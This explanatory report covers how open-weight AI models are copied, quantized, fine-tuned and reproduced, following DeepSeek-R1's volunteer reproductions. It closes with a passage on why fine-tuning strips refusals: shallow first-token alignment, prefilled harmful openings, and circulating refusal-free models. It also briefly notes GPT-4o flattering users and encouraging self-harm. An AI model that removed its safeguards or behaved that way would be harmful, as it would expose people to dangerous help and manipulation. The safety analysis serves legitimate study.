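# Rapid community replication and fine-tuning of open-weight AI models, and the risks when safeguards are removed

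## What can people do with a model once its weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have published models this way. Most such models reach the public through the website Hugging Face, where *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted more than two million models. Within hours of a large release, volunteers and small companies start compressing the model to fit smaller machines, training it further on their own data, blending it with other models and selling access to it. Much of this work is useful. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions versions for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. People can also remove the training that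 makes a model decline dangerous requests, and the developer cannot reverse that.

### Weights, training and openness

A language model performs a long series of multiplications and additions on text that software has turned into numbers. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by, and they are arranged in large grids called matrices. A file of the weights and a short description of how the matrices connect are nearly all anyone needs to run the model.

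Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Post-training then uses far less data to teach the model to follow instructions, reason at length and refuse some requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research indicating that most of a model's core knowledge comes from pretraining and is hard for developers to remove later. Developers add refusals on top of that knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It adjusts the weights in the same way, so anyone who has the weights can change the behaviors the developer trained last, including refusals.

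Software is called open source when its source code is public and its licence imposes few conditions. A model also has training data and training code, which most developers keep private, so public weights alone do not make it open source. Bengio and colleagues rank models by openness, starting with those outsiders cannot access. Next come chat applications, then paid programming interfaces (APIs) that pass requests to the developer's servers, then downloadable weights, and finally weights, data and code released together with no restriction on use. Meta's Llama models, which come with a restrictive licence and no training code, belong in the downloadable-weights category. Some companies use "open source" more loosely. Alibaba Cloud describes its 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B as "fully open-source", while NVIDIA (2026), which published a compressed version, lists the training data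 as undisclosed. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, the first year in which models with only open weights overtook open-source ones.

### Copying, deriving and reproducing

People use the word "replication" for three activities that differ enormously in difficulty.

People can copy the weights like any other file. A 54-gigabyte model takes about seven minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the copy is identical to the original.

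People can make a derivative, which is a copy of the model changed by fine-tuning, merging, editing or compression. They don't have to pay for pretraining, which accounts for most of the cost of developing the original. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

Reproducing a model's training means rebuilding the developer's method and getting similar results without copying the weights. An outsider needs the training data and the details of the method to do this. Moonshot published Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, notes that Moonshot's documentation discloses neither the pretraining datasets nor how the company collected and labelled them. Anyone with enough disk space could copy K3 in an afternoon, but outsiders would have to guess what went into its pretraining before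 they could repeat it. Volunteers have had some success at reproducing the post-training of other models.

When a headline announces that enthusiasts have "replicated" a model within a day, it nearly always refers to copies and derivatives.

### From release day onward

People can run a model only once inference software, the program that feeds text through the model, supports its design. For a prominent model, work on that support begins before the release. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July and promised the weights by 27 July. Five days before that date, vLLM (2026), an open-source project whose software runs language models on servers, was already finishing the integration with Moonshot and the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD. K3's unusual architecture forced the project to redesign part of its memory management, but vLLM still released working software on the same day as the weights (*Kimi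 K3 Is Here*, 2026). An independent programmer also took the fast code Moonshot had published for one of K3's components and improved it for an older NVIDIA chip. Within a day, the vLLM team had checked his version on newer hardware and adopted it. Model developers help make the copying fast because they want people to use the model.

Next come quantized copies. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and the saving is simple arithmetic. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each:

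27 billion weights × 2 bytes = 54 GB

27 billion weights × ½ byte = 13.5 GB

The model needs data-centre hardware or several graphics cards at the first size, but fits on one good home card with 24 GB of memory at the second. To shrink it, a program divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest of the 16 values that four bits can express. The program may also run sample text through the model to choose better scales, but it doesn't need to train anything.

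Storing a model's weights at lower precision saves somewhat less memory in practice than in theory. NVIDIA cut Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits to 4, but left parts of the network at higher precision, so memory needs fell by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 4, from 54 GB to roughly 22 GB. The 4-bit version scored slightly lower than an 8-bit version: 85.5 against 86.0 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 92.7 against 93.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems. These scores don't measure any quality lost in going from 16 bits to 8.

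By late July 2026, Hugging Face listed 634 quantized (compressed) versions of this one model. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four types of derivative that the site records: fine-tunes, adapters, quantized versions and merges. Hugging Face advises developers to upload quantized versions themselves for users with weak hardware. Quantized versions can outnumber every other type. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million hosted models, describes an IBM base model with eighteen direct descendants, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantizations. Some accounts have grown large by repackaging other people's models in formats that are easy to run. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one such account, lmstudio-community, drew 16.4% of all downloads in the data of Longpre and colleagues, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account.

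Fine-tuning takes more effort than compression, and here a shortcut called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, made the difference. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. For each one the computer must hold the weight itself, a gradient (which way to nudge it) and two running averages that steady the nudging. With two bytes for the weight and four for each of the others, that makes 14 bytes, or 378 GB for a 27-billion-parameter model. LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it:

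W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B measures 4,096 by 16 and A measures 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Only those need gradients and running averages. If the same proportion held throughout a 27-billion-parameter model, the finished correction, called an adapter, would take up about 0.4 GB, and its maker could share it without the model.

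According to the *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* from Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, 24 GB of memory is enough to train an adapter for a current 27-billion-parameter model if the underlying weights are stored at 4 bits. A home graphics card can have that much memory.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token: two to run the model forward, two to carry the error back through its layers, and two to work out how each weight should change. LoRA skips nearly all of the last two, which is consistent with the figure in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* of about 67% of the compute. Using LoRA to fine-tune a model with 27 billion weights on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each therefore takes about 10¹⁸ operations (4 × 27 billion weights × 10 million tokens). One data-centre processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second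 would finish in 45 minutes, and a home graphics card at a tenth of that speed would finish overnight. Pretraining the same model on ten trillion tokens would take the data-centre processor about 128 years.

LoRA usually performs as well as full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the 2025 experiments behind Hugging Face's guide. The company trained Llama and Qwen models with both methods, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines' explanation is that such training supplies little information. Ten thousand mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yield at most 320,000 bits if every attempt is marked only right or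 wrong, while a rank-1 adapter for a model of 8 billion parameters has 3 million trainable numbers. LoRA fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, so it is poorly suited to anything that resembles pretraining. Models with equal scores can also differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave very different structures in the weight matrices.

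Merging combines fine-tuned models without further training. If one person has fine-tuned a base model for medicine and another has fine-tuned the same base model for Portuguese, a third can average the two models' weights, using 60% of one and 40% of the other, for example, and often get a model with some of both skills. Merging runs on consumer hardware, and choosing the percentages can be the only work involved. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that roughly 30% of the models on one Hugging Face leaderboard came from merging.

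People without suitable hardware can pay a company to run open-weight models for them. Featherless, which hosts thousands of models, added K3 with a limit of about 32,000 tokens of text at a time, although the model is designed to handle a million. A hosted copy may therefore perform worse than the developer's own service. Licences can also restrict hosting. Moonshot's terms for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

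### Where the largest models differ

At 4 bits, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 TB, about a hundred times as much as the 27-billion-parameter model. Users can't shrink K3 fourfold in the usual way, because Moonshot trained it to work at 4 bits and published most of its weights in that form. Some of K3's layers are divided into 896 sub-networks, called "experts", and each token passes through only 16 of them per layer. This saves computation but little memory, because the next token may need different experts. vLLM reports that the whole model barely fits on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 processors, and that it needs at least sixteen processors of the preceding B200 generation.

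Volunteers and toolmakers have tried to shrink models further, but quality suffers. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* describes an 861 GB version that picks the same most likely next token as the original 90% of the time, and a 594 GB version that does so 79% of the time. Even the smaller one needs about 610 GB of memory. At these sizes, quality also depends a good deal on the skill of whoever does the compression. In Unsloth's own tests, which naturally favour Unsloth, another group's version of about 619 GB did so much worse at predicting text that it was close to useless.

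Adapting K3 is even harder than running it. A LoRA run has to hold the full model in memory, so it needs at least a multi-processor server. Full fine-tuning at 14 bytes per weight would take 39 TB, so storing the numbers alone would require more than a hundred B300s. In *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, Digital Trends accordingly expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer K3 at scale. The most substantial known reworking of K3 is Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* that Moonshot made it by putting K3 through another large round of reinforcement learning and changing some of its architecture.

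Size is a weaker barrier than these figures suggest. Servers can be rented by the hour, so a group needs a budget and some expertise but no data centre. Small models also keep catching up with older large ones, so work that needed a server one year may run on a desktop the next. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B beats the company's previous open flagship, a model of 397 billion parameters, on all the major coding benchmarks.

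### Changed at will, used unobserved, never recalled

Casper and colleagues say open-weight models pose special difficulties because outsiders can modify them arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly.

People can also remove a model's safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own computers usually adds filters that block harmful requests and answers. It can publish these filters with the weights, but a user who runs the model at home can leave them off. Refusals that post-training built into the weights are only somewhat harder to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude that a user can undo any of them with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can at best make the process laborious. Thousands of text models without refusals already circulate.

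People can run an open-weight model on their own machines without anyone monitoring how they use it. An API provider can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts, but the publisher of open weights sees only a download count. This privacy attracts many users, since a clinic or a law firm can keep confidential records on its own computers. It also leaves researchers with little idea of how people use these models.

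OpenAI's releases illustrate the difference in recall. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which Casper and colleagues recorded at more than 3 million downloads a month. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual users, but determined users can find another copy or use one they saved. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

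## How do volunteers reproduce a new model's training, and how close do they come?

Volunteers have been rebuilding OpenAI's models since at least 2019, when some published their own versions of GPT-2. A collective called EleutherAI formed in 2020 to replicate GPT-3, and released the smaller GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021. Distillation, a much cheaper approach that trains one model on another's outputs, caught on in March 2023. A Stanford University group made Alpaca by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. They put the cost below $600. Later that month, researchers from Berkeley and other universities made Vicuna for about $300 by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. They estimated that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but they used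 GPT-4, another OpenAI model, as the judge and tested only 80 questions. Both groups used distillation because OpenAI had not published enough about ChatGPT for anyone to repeat its training. Most of what people now call replication still relies on distillation.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model called R1 along with a description of its training. Dozens of groups tried to reproduce that training, which makes R1 the best-documented case of reproduction so far.

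### What DeepSeek published

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens' worth, before it answers. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a permissive licence, along with six smaller models distilled from R1 and a report. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner* that DeepSeek had only outlined its training recipe and had kept the datasets private.

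The report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to its pretrained model V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, without first giving it worked examples to imitate. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

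R1 itself went through more stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning traces (full written-out solutions). It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. These stages barely changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%, but improved general usefulness far more. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6.

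A later, expanded version of the report gave many of the training settings, the size of each dataset and the cost. DeepSeek used about 147,000 processor-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. These figures exclude the pretraining of V3-Base and the trial runs on a smaller model. Volunteers who started in January 2025 had few of these details, so they had to find workable settings by experiment.

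### Learning from a group of answers

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known solution and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right format.) GRPO then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

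Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.

Each correct answer: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73

Each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58

This calculation uses the standard deviation of the eight answers, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Some software divides by seven instead of eight when computing the variance, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.

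The algorithm next adjusts the weights to make the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantages. It uses clipping and a penalty to keep the model from changing too fast. For clipping, it tracks the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. Once that ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the rewarded direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. The penalty grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

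The rarer a correct answer is, the larger its advantage, which is +2.65 if only one answer in eight is correct. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore requires thousands of problems that have checkable answers and are neither too easy nor too hard for the model being trained. DeepSeek had collected such a set but did not release it.

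The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates advantages with a second model that predicts how well each partial answer will turn out. That model is usually about as large as the one being trained, so it adds substantial memory and computation. GRPO does not need this second model. DeepSeek found that carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO on a set of mathematics problems, so GRPO's main advantages are that it uses less memory and computation and is more convenient. This mattered to volunteers, who had little hardware.

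To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model generate 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps. That comes to 5.3 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. The run used 512 processors for more than eight days.

### Open-R1

About a week after R1 came out, Hugging Face started the most ambitious public attempt to rebuild it. Hugging Face's *Open R1* sets out a plan in three steps:

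1. Collect reasoning traces from R1 and use them to reproduce DeepSeek's small distilled models.
2. Reproduce the pure reinforcement learning that led to R1-Zero, which would require new datasets of mathematics, reasoning and code.
3. Combine the stages and take a base model all the way to a finished reasoning model.

Hugging Face's *Open-R1* reports that by 2 February the company had added GRPO to its free training library and could run R1 on its own cluster. On 10 February it released its first large dataset, which contains 220,000 mathematics problems. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) explains that the team used 512 NVIDIA H100 processors to generate 800,000 solutions to 400,000 problems. A program compared the final answers with known ones and found at least one correct solution for 55% of the problems. The team then used a Llama model to recheck some of the rejects and recovered another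 28,000 that the program had marked wrong, often because of formatting.

Distillation on this scale is moderately expensive. Each processor produced 15 solutions an hour at first and 25 after a change of software, so 800,000 solutions took between 32,000 and 53,000 processor-hours. At DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour, that would cost $64,000 to $107,000, or between a fifth and a third of the cost DeepSeek lists for all of R1's post-training. DeepSeek spent only 5,000 processor-hours creating its own 800,000 examples.

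Hugging Face announced that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the new data matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The new model scored a little lower, with 90.6 against 91.6 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 36.7 against 43.3 on AIME 2024. But AIME has only 30 problems, so those two percentages would correspond to 11 and 13 correct answers, a difference that could easily be luck.

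The project finished its first step on 26 May 2025, four months after it began. By then it had 350,000 checked traces in mathematics, coding and science. Its new model, OpenR1-Distill-7B, started from the same base as DeepSeek's distilled model and scored slightly higher on three of four tests: 52.7 against 51.3 on AIME 2024, 52.8 against 52.4 on GPQA Diamond (science), and 39.4 against 37.4 on LiveCodeBench (coding). It scored lower on MATH-500, with 89.0 against 93.5. The project had therefore reproduced DeepSeek's distillation using openly published data.

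Hugging Face made much less progress on the other two steps. In early February its researcher Lewis Tunstall told Meyer that a first demonstration of the whole post-training method would be ready within a few weeks. In March, according to Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the team had the main pieces for step two and planned to try GRPO on models of 32 billion parameters. It was still extending its software to run across several servers. The project's page marks only the first step as complete, and its latest news entry is the one from May. Open-R1 never published a counterpart to R1-Zero at 671 billion parameters, or a model that had gone through all of R1's stages.

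Money alone doesn't explain this, since Hugging Face had used as many processors to collect R1's traces as DeepSeek had used to train R1-Zero. It lacked a suitable set of problems and software that could run GRPO on a model of that size. It may also have lacked a strong reason to continue, because anyone who wanted R1 could download it.

### Three small reproductions

Other groups tested one part of DeepSeek's method on a model they could afford to train. TinyZero, s1 and DeepScaleR all appeared within about a month of R1. Each group did something quite different, though people often mention the three projects together.

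| | TinyZero | s1 | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32 billion | DeepSeek's own distilled model, 1.5 billion |
| Training | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) |
| Data | Number puzzles of a single type | 1,000 questions with traces | About 40,000 contest problems |
| Reported cost | Under $30 | About 7 processor-hours | About $4,500 |
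| Result | Learned to check and revise its attempts at the puzzle | 56.7% on AIME 2024 | 43.1% on AIME 2024, up from about 29% |

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TinyZero*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game suits reinforcement learning because a program can check any answer instantly. Jiayi Pan, who led the work, wrote, "We reproduced DeepSeek R1-Zero in the CountDown game, and it just works". The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* presented the result more broadly, as a copy of DeepSeek's chatbot. TinyZero showed that a very small model can learn habits such as checking its own work when the only feedback is whether its answers are right, but it did not produce a model that could do what R1 does.

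The s1 team at Stanford and other institutions used no reinforcement learning. They started with 59,000 questions, kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written, and collected solutions from Google's Gemini. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors. When the model began to end its reasoning too early, the team's software could append "Wait", which made it continue and often improved the answer. With this method, the model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. The score in the table is for a second version, for which the team replaced Gemini's reasoning traces with R1's. A thousand examples cannot teach a model much mathematics, so this result suggests that Qwen already had most of the knowledge and needed to learn how to use it in longer reasoning.

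DeepScaleR went the furthest with GRPO. Its makers took the smallest model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it on past contest problems, and its AIME score rose by about 14 percentage points. This was good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve even a tiny model after distillation. DeepScaleR depended on DeepSeek more than the other two did, because its starting model had learned to reason from R1.

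The costs in the table exclude pretraining, which Alibaba had already paid for when it made the Qwen models. The memory needed for training fell within weeks. In February 2025, Unsloth made it possible to train models of up to 15 billion parameters with GRPO in 15 GB of memory. By March, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed only 5 GB, so people could try DeepSeek's method on an ordinary gaming computer.

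### What does a reproduction prove?

Supporters of reproduction say that it keeps developers honest. A company can report any score it likes for a model that only it can run, whereas outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves. Sceptics reply that most "replications" of R1 were trained on R1's own outputs, so their success is little evidence that DeepSeek described its training accurately. Both have a point, depending on whether the claim being checked is about a model's scores or about how it was trained.

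Benchmark scores are the easiest claims to check. Hugging Face re-ran DeepSeek's six distilled models on four tests. On MATH-500, all six came within two points of DeepSeek's reported scores. The differences were larger on AIME 2024, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8 instead of 55.5, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored 63.0 instead of 70.0. Differences in software or settings are a more likely cause of the seven-point gap than luck in the sampling, which should move a score by only about one point with 64 attempts at each of 30 problems. Hugging Face thought the gaps probably came from the number of attempts per question, which DeepSeek hadn't disclosed, but DeepSeek's expanded report shows that both used 64. DeepSeek's scores broadly held up, but a difference of a few points between two laboratories' AIME results doesn't mean much.

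The sceptics have a stronger case about training. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight outside datasets for teaching models to reason by example, with between 817 and 1.4 million examples each. Seven rely on reasoning traces from R1, and the eighth mixes R1's traces with those of other models and human experts. Models trained on this data came very close to DeepSeek's. The largest dataset, AM, brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.7% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. It brought a 72-billion-parameter model to 76.5%, about three points short of R1. These results confirm that R1's traces are good training data for other models, but they can't establish whether R1 itself learned to reason in the way DeepSeek described.

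Distilled students can also be close to R1 in one field and far behind it in others. Hugging Face trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on R1's solutions to programming contests, and it beat R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Yet when the team asked its contest models simple questions outside programming, such as the capital of Switzerland, they answered in the style of the original Qwen model, without reasoning. They reasoned reliably only when the team began the answer with the marker that opens a reasoning section. Accuracy in the training data also mattered less than one might expect. In another experiment, a model trained on 200,000 unchecked solutions, many of them wrong, started out behind models trained only on checked ones but largely caught up as training continued. Much of what a student learns from these solutions seems to be a way of working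 through problems.

Reinforcement learning that starts from a base model is a better test of DeepSeek's account. Zhang and colleagues list 15 outside projects that used reinforcement learning. Ten started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and at least three from models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size. According to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), the best AIME 2024 score by April 2025 among 7-billion-parameter models trained like R1-Zero was 43.3%. R1-Zero had scored 77.9% on the same test.

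DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is probably the most informative of the 15. DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME 2024 after applying its R1-Zero method to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The DAPO team started with the same model and ordinary GRPO, and reached only 30%. After changing how the algorithm clips updates, chooses questions and treats long answers, they reached 50% and published their code and data. So another team could make the method work, but DeepSeek's first report left out too much for a competent team to reproduce the result from it. DeepSeek's expanded report does call the choice of clipping limit crucial.

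Outsiders also found problems with DeepSeek's method that the company had not mentioned. The form of GRPO that many groups used divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 therefore receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. This lighter penalty may lead the model to write more long wrong answers. *OR Else* (2026) notes that a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes this bias and uses fewer tokens. DeepSeek had presented the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer, but some of that growth may come from the bias, at least in models trained with the length-divided formula.

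DeepSeek's best-known observation, an "aha moment" during training when R1-Zero suddenly began to write "wait" and reconsider its steps, held up less well. The company took this as evidence that reinforcement learning alone can produce sophisticated reasoning. Within three weeks of R1's release, however, Hugging Face reported that researchers at Sea AI Lab had found that base models would reflect on their own answers when simply prompted to. At that time people had also failed to get the same gains from GRPO with Llama 3 as with Qwen, which again suggests that the starting model matters a great deal. The expanded *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3-Base had seen a significant amount of reasoning text in pretraining, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning clearly made the model far better at mathematics, but it probably strengthened habits the model already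 had.

Several public collections of programming problems come with test cases, and their makers describe them as verifiable, meaning that a program counts as correct if it passes the tests. Hugging Face checked this with seven problems from the contest site CodeForces for which R1's solution had passed every public test. It submitted the solutions to the site, and all seven failed. CodeForces displays only about the first 500 characters of a test, so the public collections contain the short, easy cases and lack the ones that expose slow or faulty programs. Anyone who uses such tests for reinforcement learning will reward wrong programs.

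Some scores also need caution, because a model that has already seen the test questions will score too high. Only two of the dataset projects in Zhang and colleagues' survey clearly reported removing test questions from their training data. One of them, Light-R1, found that part of MATH-500 had leaked into several other projects' datasets, including Open-R1's. This may be why so many models of very different quality score above 90 on that test.

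Reproduction has not settled the claims that drew the most press attention. Several outside researchers examined DeepSeek's computing cost figures and found them plausible to within an order of magnitude, but nobody has confirmed them by repeating the full run. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models without permission. DeepSeek says in its expanded report that it did not deliberately add such outputs to V3-Base's pretraining data, but outsiders can't check this without the data.

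The reproductions also left out R1's safety training. DeepSeek trained a separate model on 106,000 examples to recognize unsafe answers and used it as a source of rewards in the final stage. The 15 reinforcement learning projects rewarded correct answers, proper formatting and sometimes suitable length. A volunteer's version can therefore match R1 at mathematics without refusing the requests R1 would refuse, and distillation may weaken any tendency to refuse that the starting model had.

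### Since R1

Reproduction has continued, mostly with smaller models. The volunteers of OpenThoughts, who published one of the first sets of R1's traces, were still uploading new 32-billion-parameter models in 2026. GRPO has become a standard starting point for research. *Klear-Reasoner* proposes a different way to clip GRPO's updates, and *OR Else*, from July 2026, keeps GRPO's comparison within a group but replaces the clipping. One of the largest open projects is INTELLECT-3, which the start-up Prime Intellect released in November 2025. The company took a 106-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, trained it with reinforcement learning on 512 processors, and published its code and the problems it used for training. This showed that a small company could run this kind of training on a model three times the size of the early R1 reproductions, although Prime Intellect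 was not trying to copy a particular model.

A few developers publish nearly everything. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and K2 Think V2 come with their full datasets, so an outsider with enough computing power could repeat the training from the beginning. NVIDIA publishes a complete recipe for Nemotron 3 Super, a stronger model, but only part of the data, an estimated 8 to 10 trillion of the 25 trillion tokens it used. The largest category NVIDIA lists as missing is code, at about 14% of the total.

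Volunteers have not kept up with trillion-parameter models. No outside group is known to have reproduced Kimi K3's training, or even just its post-training. Reinforcement learning increases the hardware needed, because the model has to generate millions of long answers as well as learn from them. A group would also have to guess which problems the model was trained on, as R1's imitators did.

No one is known to have reproduced R1 at full size either, so this is less of a change than it seems. In both cases, outsiders could copy the weights within hours and train smaller models on the outputs within weeks. With R1, they also had enough information to test the training method on models a twentieth of its size, and those tests exposed several of the method's weaknesses. Whether they can do the same for a newer model depends more on how much its developer explains than on the model's size.

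## Why does fine-tuning weaken a model's refusals?

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model want it to be better at a task such as translation, programming or legal work, and their training data contains nothing harmful. Even so, the fine-tuned model is often more likely than the original to answer dangerous requests. Post-training teaches a model to refuse such requests but leaves in place most of the knowledge it would need to answer them, and further training easily weakens the refusals.

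### The first words of an answer

Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it. After "I cannot", the most likely continuation is an apology or an explanation, whatever the request was.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed how heavily refusals depend on a response's first few words. Given 330 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The base version of Llama 2, which had been pretrained but not trained to refuse, seldom started a refusal but could continue one. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers start with a refusal phrase, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

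Qi and colleagues also compared each chat model with its base version, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that the two differed most over the first few tokens. Refusal training puts little pressure on later tokens, because people don't normally write training examples in which a helpful answer turns into a refusal halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the rest of a harmful answer, so it is never penalized for being able to write it.

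The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose the two factors are 0.7 and 0.9 before refusal training, so their product is 0.63. Training can cut the first factor to 0.02 without changing the second, which lowers the product to 0.018. The model now looks safe, but anything that restores the first factor brings the harmful answers back. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmful answers 42% of the time when given the first five tokens.

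A modest change in a model's scores is enough to restore that first factor. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score, and the difference between two candidates' scores is the logarithm of the odds between them. If the opening is treated as a simple choice between refusing and complying, a model that refuses 98% of the time has a gap of

ln(0.98 ÷ 0.02) = 3.9

If fine-tuning shifts the scores by 5 in favor of complying, the gap becomes −1.1, and the chance of a refusal is

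1 ÷ (1 + e^1.1) = 0.25

The same shift lowers the refusal rate much less in a model that starts with a larger gap, but ordinary tests can't measure large gaps. A model with a gap of 6 refuses 99.75% of the time and one with a gap of 8 refuses 99.97%, so on 330 requests the first would fail to refuse about once and the second probably never. After a shift of 5, the first would refuse 73% of the time and the second 95%. A near-perfect refusal rate at release is therefore a poor guide to how well a model's refusals will withstand fine-tuning.

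### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this gap inside Llama 3.1 8B in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave the model extra refusal training, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Stanford's Alpaca dataset. At each layer they calculated how strongly the model favored refusing words over complying ones for the start of its answer. Before the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. Afterwards, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

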